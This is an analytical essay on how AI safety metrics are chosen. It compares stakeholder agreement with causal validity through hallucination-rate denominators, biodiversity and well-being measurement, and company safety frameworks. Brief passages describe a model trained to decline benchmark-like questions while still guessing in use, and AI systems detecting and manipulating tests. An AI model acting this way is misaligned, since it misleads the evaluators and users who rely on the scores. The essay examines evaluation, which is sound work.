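# Choosing metrics for AI safety and dangerous capabilities: stakeholder agreement or causal validity

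## What a safety metric is, and two standards for choosing one

An AI safety metric is a rule that turns observations of an AI system into a number or grade bearing on the harm the system might do. Companies publish these results when they release a model, customers and regulators read them, and some help decide whether a model ships with extra safeguards. Someone has to decide which answers to count as a measure of "honesty", "cyber capability" or "hallucination rate", even though these names sound like properties that can be read directly off the system. There are two broad standards for making that decision well. Under the first, the people with a stake in the measure choose it, provided evaluators can take the measurement and use it where they need it. Under the second, a metric is acceptable only if it tracks something real and differences in that thing show up as differences in the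 score.

The range of things to measure depends on what "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. It contrasts this with a Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to large-scale disasters from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, which includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that harm reduction explains why such different projects already count as one field, and that a narrower definition leads people to neglect research that would have prevented harm. Under the Safety Conception, a test for false or biased answers is as much a safety test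 as a test for help with bioweapons.

This defines a field by its aim. "Safety" is probably not one property that a model has more or less of, and the definition doesn't imply that it is. A model that rarely insults anyone may still be good at breaking into computers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also remark in a footnote that safety work assumes that the outcome it tries to prevent is harmful and that, with enough information, one can measure whether it occurs. Most of the trouble over metrics starts with one of these two assumptions.

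### From a worry to a decision

Suppose a hospital worries that a chatbot will confidently give its staff false drug doses. To turn this worry into something measurable, an evaluator has to name a construct, the property behind it, which might be the chatbot's tendency to guess when it does not know. The evaluator can't observe that tendency directly, so they pick a proxy that is easier to observe, such as the chatbot's answers to a few thousand hard questions with known answers. A metric turns those answers into a number, for instance wrong answers divided by some total. The hospital then sets a threshold, a level of the metric that triggers a decision, such as keeping the chatbot out of the wards if the metric is above 10%.

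Proxies are hard to avoid. Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that evaluators cannot measure capability or risk directly. They infer both from benchmark results, usage logs and user surveys, much as psychologists infer intelligence or extraversion from test items. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the company's November 2026 models, the contents list groups many of the tests by the threshold they inform. It includes evaluations for "High" and for "Critical" biological capabilities, "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities and "High" AI self-improvement, along with a set of "additional informational assessments" with no threshold in the title.

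Most constructs in this area are either capabilities or propensities. A capability is what a system can do as tasks get harder; Harding and Kirk-Giannini call it, crudely by their own account, a performance ceiling. A propensity is what a system tends to do as incentives and cues change. The two can change independently. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate had dropped from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy on the same questions had risen only modestly. The drop came mainly from the model declining to answer much more often when it didn't have the answer.

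A metric also needs reliability and validity. Reliability means that repeated measurements of an unchanged system give consistent values. Perrier notes that AI systems complicate this because they can change internally in ways an evaluator cannot directly see. Validity means that the metric measures the construct it is named after. Reliability is easier to show. In *AA-Omniscience*, the paper behind the benchmark that produced those hallucination rates, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005 for each (presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so below half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100). This is good evidence of reliability but no evidence of validity, because a test with a corrupted answer key would give equally consistent scores.

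### The two standards in their simplest form

Stakeholders are the parties with a claim on the choice of metric: developers, regulators, users, the people a system affects, and the public. Stakeholder conventionalism is the view that a measure is properly chosen when these parties agree on it within practical limits. The limits are measurability (evaluators can measure the property reliably at acceptable cost and risk), comparability (scores mean the same across systems, laboratories and dates) and locality (the measure fits the place, language, group or use at hand). In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) says that a number of philosophers of measurement hold the underlying idea, that a measure is politically legitimate if its designers followed a procedure that aligned their value judgements with those of the relevant stakeholders. He argues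 against this criterion using the history of earthquake scales.

A metric has causal validity if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the score. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his co-authors set out these two conditions for psychological tests. A thermometer meets them because temperature exists and a hotter room makes the mercury rise. An evaluator may also want the property to be an explanatorily important quantity, meaning that it comes in amounts and accounts for a range of behaviour or outcomes beyond the test. For example, a model's score on a hacking exercise might accurately reflect its skill at that exercise without helping to predict break-ins.

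Papers on AI evaluation seldom use either name, and their positions do not always fit just one of the two standards. Perrier holds that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose, which sounds like conventionalism. But he also wants formal criteria for when a numerical scale captures the structure of what it represents, and a committee cannot make a scale do that by agreeing that it does.

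### Conventions that matter and conventions that do not

Every measure involves some convention, but Ohnesorge calls a choice value-laden only if the evidence does not force it and it has morally significant consequences. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is not value-laden, because nobody is better or worse off for it. Neither is the choice between tracking global temperature with instruments and asking people how warm they feel, because although it has consequences, the evidence settles it. His example of a value-laden choice is whether statisticians assign the carbon dioxide from a traded product to the country that made the product or the country that consumed it. Both definitions are purely descriptive, but they will very likely lead to different policies about who is responsible for the emissions.

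All of this appears in a single AI benchmark, AA-Omniscience. The original version, by Jackson and colleagues, has 6,000 difficult factual questions across 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model being tested has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. Its headline score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. The factor of 100 is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and makes the score easier to read. The choice of which AI model would grade the answers mattered, but the team had evidence to guide it and picked the model that agreed best with human graders.

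The designers set the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one, and gave no points for declining to answer. Suppose a model that is right with probability *q* gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses *p* points for a wrong one. Its expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*)*p*, which is above zero when *q* exceeds *p* ÷ (1 + *p*). With *p* = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with *p* = 4, when it is more than 80% sure. Testing cannot establish how sure a model ought to be before it tells a nurse a dose or a student a date. Jackson and colleagues report an awkward result of their setting, that a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. They add that this case is rare in practice, since even the most reticent model attempted 42% of the questions.

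The company is fairly open about the judgement behind its metric. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up factual information, but that in other work, such as coding a new feature, attempts that might fail are useful. Many people would agree, but this is still a value judgement, and the dispute between the two standards is about such judgements.

### One hallucination rate, several denominators

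The choice of denominator can change which model scores better on a safety metric. Suppose two models either answer a question or decline it. In this invented example, Model A answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while Model B answers 30% correctly and guesses wrongly on 40% of the rest. Model B has the lower error rate on the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but Model A has the lower error rate across all questions, at 23.6% compared with 28%.

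| Invented results on 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong | 236 | 280 |
| Declined | 164 | 420 |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 59% | 40% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 23.6% | 28% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 28.2% | 48.3% |

Divided by the questions each model failed to get right, B looks better. Divided by all the questions, A does, and by the answers given A is far ahead. The first two rates differ by a simple factor:

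wrong out of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × wrong out of questions not answered correctly

That is 0.40 × 0.59 = 0.236 for A and 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 for B. A model that knows more has fewer questions to guess on, so it can guess more often when it doesn't know the answer and still make fewer false statements.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%, describing the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. The benchmark's own page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines it as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The denominator therefore includes every question the model did not get fully right, although the shorter description might suggest it includes only unanswered questions. It excludes fully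 correct answers, so the rate is not a share of the whole test.

The reversal also happens with real models. On Artificial Analysis' page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies wrong answers on about 12% of all questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which implies wrong answers on about 22% of all questions. Haiku therefore has the better hallucination rate but gives more false answers. The implied figures are calculated from rounded ones, though rounding doesn't change the order. The two models took different versions of the test, but the newer version is if anything harder, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored on average 2 points lower on it.

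Other researchers use the same words for different fractions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts every response as aligned with the facts, hallucinated or abstained, and reports each as a share of all responses. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, tied at 38.8% aligned but had hallucination rates of 30% and 58.67%, respectively. Because their aligned shares were equal, switching between the three denominators could not change which model had the higher rate. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a hallucination whenever a model answered but should have abstained. On its stress test of 100 questions, where abstaining is always the right response, even a correct guess would count as a hallucination.

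Readers easily lose track of how a metric is defined. The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the AA-Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two can't both be right because they add up to more than 100%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions the model didn't answer correctly. 88% of that is about 40% of all questions, and subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the model's published score of 13.

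Under the stakeholder standard, practical limits do not help much in choosing a denominator, since every rate in the table comes from the same counts, takes the same effort to produce, and is comparable as long as publishers state what they divided by. The choice therefore depends on agreement, and stakeholders have reasons to differ. Someone who asks a chatbot everyday questions cares how often it will mislead them, which is the rate over all questions. A clinic that looks up routine matters elsewhere and consults the chatbot only for questions at the edge of its staff's knowledge has more reason to care about the rate over failures. Developers will probably prefer whichever rate makes their model look better. Publishing both rates is a compromise, but anyone who needs a single ranking still has to choose. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how the company combines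 its tests into one index, with weights of 10% for AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% for the complement of the hallucination rate. With those weights, the invented Model A earns 8.05 points and Model B earns 6. If the two weights were swapped, B would lead by 7.5 to 7.1.

Causal validity requires the evaluator to say which property the metric is meant to measure. If that property is the tendency to guess when ignorant, the rate over all questions measures it poorly, because the rate changes with the model's knowledge even when its tendency to guess stays fixed. The rate over failures is better but still imperfect. A's 400 failures are probably harder questions than B's 700, so part of the gap between 59% and 40% may come from the questions. Comparing the models only on questions that both failed would be fairer. Some wrong answers are also not guesses, since a model may have learned a falsehood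 and be repeating it with confidence.

If the construct is instead the amount of false information that reaches users, the rate over all questions fits better. Its dependence on knowledge is not a flaw in this case, because a model that knows more misleads people less often. An evaluator who accepts causal validity can therefore object when someone reports one of these rates as if it were the other. But causal validity gives no reason to prefer one construct to the other, so a hospital, a developer and a regulator could accept every measurement in the table and still want different numbers reported.

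## The case for letting stakeholders choose the measure

Evidence of causal validity can show that a metric measures the property it is named for, but someone still has to decide which property to measure. Conservation biologists have faced this problem with biodiversity for about forty years, and philosophers who study their field have developed the fullest argument for letting stakeholders choose. According to Sarkar (2014), in *Biodiversity and Systematic Conservation Planning for the Twenty-first Century*, the word began in 1986 as office shorthand for "biological diversity" among the organisers of a forum in Washington. Six years later governments agreed a treaty to protect biodiversity, and planners needed a way to tell which forests had more of it.

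### Choosing what counts

Sahotra Sarkar, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that biology alone cannot determine what "biodiversity" covers. In *Diversity* (2010) he rejects the obvious definition, all natural variety at every level of organisation, because conservation would then aim to protect every living thing, and nobody could plan for that. Planners therefore have to pick "constituents", the features of the living world that they think deserve protection, and Sarkar calls this a cultural choice.

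Different groups have chosen to protect different things. In the United States, the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gives priority to species at risk, while The Nature Conservancy, a large charity, works with types of habitat. Sarkar adds that Australia and India accept some of both, and that some traditional cultures protect sacred groves and everything in them. He even defends the costly American effort to save the bald eagle, which was common in Canada and in no danger of global extinction, because constituents may include species that people simply find charismatic.

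Planners can rarely count the constituents directly. If they choose all the species in a region, for example, no survey team will find every one before the plan is due. So planners use "estimator surrogates", such as soil type, rainfall or dominant vegetation, as stand-ins. AI evaluators would call the constituent the construct and the estimator surrogate the proxy.

Sarkar holds that researchers can test empirically whether an estimator surrogate is good enough. They draw up one conservation plan from the surrogates and another from the constituents, then check whether the two agree. In 2005, he and his colleagues found that small sets of environmental variables passed this test for several choices of constituents, a useful result because such data exist for almost the whole world. But planners cannot learn from any survey whether species were the right constituents to choose.

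Sarkar's view of how to choose constituents has changed. In 2002 he was a conventionalist, holding that convention settled the choice. He later found this unsatisfactory and argued that people should deliberate about constituents as they would about any other policy, giving reasons for what is worth keeping. In 2012 he added three conditions: the entities must be biotic, the set must capture their variability, and the choice must take into account taxonomic spread, meaning how widely the entities range across the tree of life.

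A measure also has to be quantifiable and possible to estimate in practice. *Diversity* requires it to be economical too, because people also want land for houses and farms, and a measure is poor if it leads them to use protected land for duplicates.

### The procedure that defines the term

Planners use these choices in a procedure called place prioritisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) sets out formally. They divide a region into cells, list their surrogates, and set a target for each surrogate, such as protecting every species in at least one cell. Then they either look for the smallest set of cells that meets all the targets, or fix the number of cells and look for the set that meets as many targets as possible.

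In a 2005 book, Sarkar used this procedure to define biodiversity as "what is being optimized by the place prioritization procedures" when planners run them on their chosen surrogates. Philosophers call this an implicit definition. It fixes a term's meaning through rules that use the term, without listing necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it.

In Sarkar's account of the planning stages, stakeholders identify the constituents, society decides how much risk to a site is acceptable, and planners consult local people before carrying anything out. He sees no reason to expect that an algorithm could choose the constituents, even partly, and algorithms are used after people have said what they want to represent.

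In Sarkar's best illustration, a government can afford to protect only two of three habitats. A and B are both rich in species but share most of them, while C has few species but includes some found in neither A nor B. With invented numbers, suppose A has 50 species and B has 48, with 45 in common, and C has 12, none of which live in A or B.

| Pair protected | Species protected in at least one site | Species protected in both sites |
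|---|---|---|
| A and B | 53 | 45 |
| A and C | 62 | 0 |
| B and C | 60 | 0 |

A planner who ranks sites by richness, the number of species in each, picks A and B and saves 53 species. A planner who instead counts the species each site would add to those already protected picks A and C and saves 62, because after A, site B adds only 3 species and C adds 12. Ecologists call this added amount complementarity, and it has been central to conservation planning since the 1980s. Both planners counted correctly. Richness describes a single site well, and if the government could afford only one, A would be the right choice.

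The targets matter as much as the measure. Suppose the government worries about fires and wants each species to survive in two places. A and B then meet the target for 45 species, and the other pairs meet it for none. The worst plan becomes the best only because people want something different from the same habitats.

### Why no index does everything

A critic might reply that a sufficiently clever index could combine everything people mean by diversity. *Diversity* lists six conditions that ecologists have proposed for such a measure:

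- Richness: more species make a community more diverse.
- Evenness: more equal numbers of each species make it more diverse.
- Abundance rarity: the presence of scarcer species makes it more diverse.
- Geographical rarity: so does the presence of species with small ranges.
- Distinctiveness: so does the presence of species with few close relatives.
- Abundance transfer: diversity rises when a common species loses some of its share and a rare one gains the same amount.

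Each sounds reasonable alone, but no ranking can match all three. A community of 90 beetles and 10 moths has the same richness as one of 50 beetles and 50 moths, if beetles and moths count as one species each. The second community is more diverse by evenness, but the first is more diverse by abundance rarity, at least on a plain reading, because its moths are scarcer.

The Shannon index, a common compromise, is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each species' share of the individuals. It is about 0.33 for the lopsided community and 0.69 for the balanced one, so it ranks the more even community as more diverse. Its only inputs are the shares. *In defence of biodiversity* (Burch-Brown and Archer, 2017) compares a community of three maple species with one of a maple, a pine and a frog. If each species has the same number of individuals, the Shannon index is the same for both communities, though almost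 anyone would call the one with the frog more diverse.

Sarkar reaches the general result by a different argument. He reports that only richness satisfies both distinctiveness and abundance transfer, and richness fails on evenness. (This must rely on a weak reading of abundance transfer, since a shift in shares doesn't change the number of species.) He concludes that there is no single concept of ecological diversity. He adds that after half a century it is still unclear what the measures other than richness are good for. That fits his view that a measure needs a purpose, but someone who favours causal validity could conclude instead that ecologists should have looked harder for quantities that explain something.

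### Letting nature supply the units

James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny took a similar position in a 2008 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they want to first identify "natural" units, which pick out recognisable and causally salient properties, and then measure variation among them. Their main unit is the species, which they understand as a lineage with its own evolutionary tendencies and fate.

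The reason is causal. Within a species, sexual reproduction keeps mixing genes, so unusual variants tend to drift back towards the average. Once two populations stop interbreeding, their differences can last. A list of species is therefore also a rough catalogue of the varied organisms in a region and of the variation on which evolution can act there. Maclaurin and Sterelny add other dimensions where species counts fall short, such as the range of body forms within a lineage. If they are right, a charity that protected sacred groves and ignored species would leave out something important about the living world, however many people agreed with its choice.

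This explains why counting species is more than a habit, but it does not easily yield a single measure. Sarkar describes two areas of Texas with two species each. One has two disease-carrying insects so alike that biologists did not firmly distinguish them until the 1970s, and the other has an endangered beetle and an endangered crustacean that live only in that region. The two areas have equal species richness. Burch-Brown and Archer add that variation within a species can matter a great deal. If plants of one species flower at different times, some may still flower while their pollinators are active when the climate shifts, and a species list does not record this variation.

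Burch-Brown and Archer also raise an objection that applies to any attempt to define a property by its causal importance. Ecologists want to find out which kinds of variety affect how an ecosystem behaves. If only causally important variety counted as biodiversity, they would have to answer that question before they knew what they were studying, and the answer might differ from one ecosystem to the next. Even a complete causal account of species wouldn't settle whether a government should spend its money on beetles or eagles.

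### Can a chosen measure be mistaken?

A more basic problem with Sarkar's 2005 definition is that the planning procedure cannot fail to capture biodiversity, because biodiversity is defined as whatever the procedure optimises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with temperature, which we do not take to be simply whatever thermometers measure. If it were, a faulty thermometer would be right by definition. Different procedures also optimise different things, and so define different properties. In the three-habitat example, the planner who wants each species in one place and the planner who wants it in two would not be disagreeing about biodiversity, because they would be using the word for two different properties.

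The best reply to the charge that the procedure cannot be wrong draws on Sarkar's later work. A plan can miss its targets, an estimator surrogate can fail to track the constituents, and a set of constituents can break one of the three conditions. A list of rock formations would fail because rocks are not alive, and a list containing only deer would fail because it lacks taxonomic spread. But fieldwork alone cannot show that a list meeting all three conditions is the wrong one. Sarkar treats that list as a policy about what to conserve, open to criticism on ethical and political grounds. This answers the worry that any list would be acceptable, but it does not make biodiversity a discoverable quantity like temperature.

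Sarkar largely concedes the objection that different procedures define different things. He accepts that what biodiversity should be depends on the norms of the culture concerned, and he denies that it is in general a global good for outsiders to legislate about. The drawback is that a country that counts species at risk and a charity that counts habitat types can each report progress, but their results can't be compared on the same scale.

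A different objection, from Burch-Brown and Archer, is that if "biodiversity" means whatever conservation biologists protect, then they explain nothing by saying that their work protects biodiversity. Burch-Brown and Archer also ask why one profession's values should define the term, and Sarkar can partly answer this by including other stakeholders. It is harder to answer their worry about open debate, which is that once people have built their values into the definition, it becomes difficult to ask plainly which kinds of variety are valuable.

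### Dropping the word, or keeping it

Carlos Santana, another philosopher, proposed in 2014 that conservation biologists stop using the concept of biodiversity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks planners reason from estimator surrogates to constituents, from constituents to biodiversity, and from biodiversity to whatever is biologically valuable, and that they would do better to skip the biodiversity step. His evidence is that different kinds of diversity do not reliably rise and fall together. In South Africa's Cape region, for example, one study found more species in the west but more evolutionary diversity in the east. Many people would also welcome the loss of some diversity, such as the Ebola virus. Santana wants people to argue directly about their shared values, using tools from politics and economics. In a way this makes stakeholder choice more important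 than it is for Sarkar, because people could no longer use a scientific-sounding word to obscure their values.

Sarkar replies that this would mean rebuilding a whole discipline's practice to resolve an ambiguity. Burch-Brown and Archer answer more directly that biodiversity, understood as the variety of life, is a scientifically useful concept. Biologists since Darwin and Wallace have wanted to explain it and have used it to explain other things. In 2012, seventeen ecologists reported in *Nature* that losing biodiversity makes communities of organisms less efficient at capturing resources and producing biomass, drawing on evidence about genetic, species and functional diversity. If variety has similar effects in whichever dimension it occurs, the general concept is useful even though the dimensions vary independently.

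That answers Santana, but only conditionally. Burch-Brown and Archer note that many of the experiments were short and focused on plants, and that something else, such as a particular keystone species, might be producing the effects. They claim only that ecologists have some justification for treating biodiversity as a possible explanation.

Bocchi, in *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices*, argues that conflicting measures do not necessarily show that a concept is defective. That inference makes sense on a "reflective" model, in which a property causes its measurements, so different measures of it should move together. On a "formative" model, the measurements jointly make up the property. Researchers build socioeconomic status out of income, education and financial security, and they don't drop the concept because a badly paid scholar scores high on education and low on income.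 Bocchi also rejects the assumption that scientists must define a concept before they measure it. The concept of temperature began with bodily sensation and changed as instruments improved.

Bocchi claims only that sceptics need to argue for the reflective model, not that the formative model is right for biodiversity. But the formative model protects the concept from Santana's evidence by giving up the requirement that the property cause the score, which is half of causal validity. Someone must then decide which parts to include and how heavily to weight them, and the parts themselves do not determine either choice. Artificial Analysis has to make the same choices when it combines its AI tests into one index.

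### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Another argument for stakeholder choice comes from research on well-being. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) start from "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. They use the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's definition, in which facts guide how people apply a thick concept, applying it supports conclusions about what to do, and people's interests and values shape what it covers. For example, parents can see that a child is doing badly, which gives them a reason to help. But people who disagree about whether doing well means feeling good, being satisfied or having certain abilities are disagreeing about the good life.

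Researchers can turn a thick concept into a technical term and ignore its evaluative side, make the value judgement themselves, or settle it through a legitimate political process that includes the stakeholders. Alexandrova and Fabian accept technical terms in theoretical work far from any application, and researchers' own judgement when a finding holds on any definition. They want stakeholders involved when research is close to policy, because whoever writes the definition gains power. For example, British economists identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy. Such advice can lead the state to make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit, and people required to attend might well want a say in how "well-being" was defined.

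Asking people how satisfied they are does not give them a say in the measure, because somebody else has chosen the question and the scale. Alexandrova and Fabian want members of the public, researchers and service staff to produce the measure together, and they divide the work by expertise. The public knows most about what the concept should include, researchers about how to represent it with numbers, and service staff about how to collect the answers, though each group can contribute to every part.

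They tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether its work helped people to "thrive". A survey in the charity's newsletter drew 1,550 responses from people who used its services. A working group that equally represented people who had known financial insecurity, charity staff and academics then held 23 interviews with one another. The academics drew out themes, and the group debated them until it agreed on a theory of thriving. The charity's board then commented on the theory, as did a workshop of 12 more people who had experienced hardship. Most of the workshop's suggestions concerned wording and presentation, and its participants approved the final report. The project paid participants the London living wage.

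The group ended up with a construct and some possible questionnaire items, but no fully validated scale. Turn2us had already found capability surveys too burdensome for people desperate for money, and standard well-being questions not sensitive enough to detect the changes its help made. It decided that its activities needed different measures, which it would develop as it went along. The pilot is therefore good evidence that people with different expertise can agree on what to measure, but much weaker evidence that they can turn that agreement into a sound measurement. The people surveyed were also readers of the charity's own newsletter, who may differ from other people facing hardship.

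Alexandrova and Fabian admit other limits. Their method may not suit national statistics, where the population is large and the purposes are vague, and an organisation can use participation as public relations. Technical quality may also suffer. In health research, patients may say that an ability is crucial to their lives, but specialists may drop the question about it because it has the wrong statistical properties. Alexandrova and Fabian would sometimes accept a statistically worse scale to keep such questions. Ohnesorge objects that adding legitimacy as an extra layer on top of ordinary science rests on an unsubstantiated premise. The LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026) summarises Alexandrova's later work with Alessandra Basso, which finds tensions among four kinds of consideration in the design of inequality measures and recommends compromises case by case.

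### Whose values, and which choices?

"Stakeholders" can mean the people whose lives a measure affects or the public at large, and the two may disagree. Alexandrova and Fabian involve the affected people, whereas Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* that scientists who must appeal to values should use those of the public or its representatives. On this view, being open about one's own values is not enough to give the public grounds for trust. Schroeder (2016) acknowledges in *Using Democratic Values in Science* that the proposal places a moral burden on some scientists. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder considers whether a scientist may veto public values that she finds morally unacceptable, and the subtitle, "When Scientists Should Ignore the Public", suggests that sometimes she may.

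Some value choices need more agreement than others. Schroeder, in *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?*, distinguishes choices that users of a measure can adjust afterwards from choices that are fixed once the figures are published. The example is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a unit of lost health. If life expectancy is 80 and an accident kills people aged 30 and 40, the loss is 50 + 40 = 90 DALYs. The original measure gave extra weight to health lost between the ages of 9 and 54. A health minister who dislikes this can use a breakdown by age to estimate the result under other weights.

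The choice of life expectancy is much harder to undo. Christopher Murray, who helped design the DALY, noticed that if it used local life expectancies, the death of a 40-year-old woman in Kigali would count for less than the same death in Paris. He therefore applied one life expectancy worldwide. A user switching between the two methods would need deaths broken down by age, sex and place, and life expectancies for every group. Schroeder concludes that economists have stronger reason to build in the values that users cannot easily add later, even when those values are more controversial.

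The denominator of a hallucination rate is adjustable, because readers can compute the rate they prefer if the publisher releases the counts of right, wrong and declined answers. The choice of subjects is closer to fixed. If the test has no questions about drug doses, a hospital cannot learn from the results how well the model answers them, so the designers have more reason to consult hospitals about the questions than about the denominator.

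### How far the argument carries over to AI

These philosophers were writing about forests, poverty and health, but the structure of their argument carries over to AI. One term covers several properties that can vary separately, no finding settles which one to measure, and a decision depends on which is chosen, so the people who will live with the decision should have a say in that choice. The argument fits "safety" well, and also "honesty", which is a thick concept by Anderson's definition. It fits "cyber capability" less well, because stakeholders can choose which kinds of software to include in a test, but whether a model can break into a given program does not depend on anyone's values.

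AI systems also differ from habitats because a developer can train a model to score well on an agreed metric. Suppose stakeholders settle on the hallucination rate over questions the model fails to answer correctly. The developer could lower this rate by rewarding the model for declining questions like those in the test, even if the model still guessed in ordinary use. People can exploit conservation measures too, for instance by managing land for the one orchid that earns a subsidy, but training is more direct because it can repeatedly adjust the system itself in whatever direction improves the score.

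A surrogate passes Sarkar's test if it leads to the same plan as the constituents would. In an AI system, a surrogate might pass when stakeholders agree on it and fail after the next round of training, even if every stakeholder is still content with it. Evaluators would have to repeat the test on each newly trained model, using evidence that the developer had not trained on.

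## Who chooses AI safety measures in practice

For the most serious risks, the company that builds an AI model usually also chooses how to measure its dangers and which results require stronger safeguards. Governments and outside researchers have added procedures for consulting many more people. But even when a procedure collects a thousand comments, one party may still make the decision, so it matters who proposes a measure, who comments on it, who decides and who can object.

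### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe dangers and responding when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic released its first in September 2023. The research centre GovAI reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic defined levels of capability, matched each with safeguards, and promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI adds that company frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a measure that one developer picks can shape the rules for others.

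The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, which cover help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic will treat the research threshold as met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation.

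Anthropic uses "doubled" to mean that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In its example, a normal year multiplies computing power by 3 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double the rate multiplies the total by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. The February 2026 wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) fixed the wording in April after readers pointed out that it was unclear.

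Those readers had influence but no authority. Under version 2 of the policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic reworded the threshold for new weapons to track the danger better. Revisions of that kind can improve causal validity, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new threshold is more accurate or just more convenient. Anthropic itself found its research threshold hard to apply. In February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than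 we would like".

Developers also disagree about which dangers to track. In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed the company's focus to three "Tracked Categories" of capability. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Their Fortune article also describes a split among safety experts, some of whom praised the clearer risk categories. Five months later, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework, and neither company needed outside agreement to make its change.

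### Six problems from 2024

In an early critique, *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) treated the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, in which the company observes test results, infers from them an unobservable quantity called catastrophic risk, and assigns each AI model to one of several ordered safety levels. She found six problems, one of which Anthropic has since addressed fairly well. The first policy counted only devastation "directly caused" by an AI model, which left out indirect routes such as an arms race. The current policy covers the destabilisation of global systems, and its research threshold is partly about sudden shifts in the balance of power.

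She also complained that the safety levels had no defined top. Anthropic no longer bases its recommendations on levels. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and it concedes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This change removes the problem of the undefined top level but gives outsiders less to check.

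The other four problems remain, at least in part:

- Several models that are each safe alone might be dangerous together. Anthropic now reports on risk across all its deployed models, but none of its thresholds describes a combination with another company's.
- The numbers lack a justification. Kasirzadeh asked why a catastrophe should start at thousands of deaths and not at 100,000. One could now ask why the research threshold uses a cost factor of five and not two.
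- Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, cannot cover every attack. This has probably got worse, since Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly detect and manipulate tests.
- A developer that wrongly rates its model as safe may face no penalty. Outside reviewers make such errors easier to catch, but the policy itself is still voluntary.

Kasirzadeh saw the choice of numbers as partly a question of power. A company that argues for a higher death toll in the definition of catastrophe can move its own model into a lower risk class without changing the model.

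### Codes and guidance from governments

Independent experts chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on successive drafts. The European Commission and the member states then endorsed the code as a way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta declined. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained during the drafting that model providers had privileged access to the chairs.

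The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. But each company writes its own thresholds for these risks, mostly in terms of capabilities, and must justify them to the EU's AI Office. The thousand participants therefore helped choose the constructs, but developers still choose most of the metrics.

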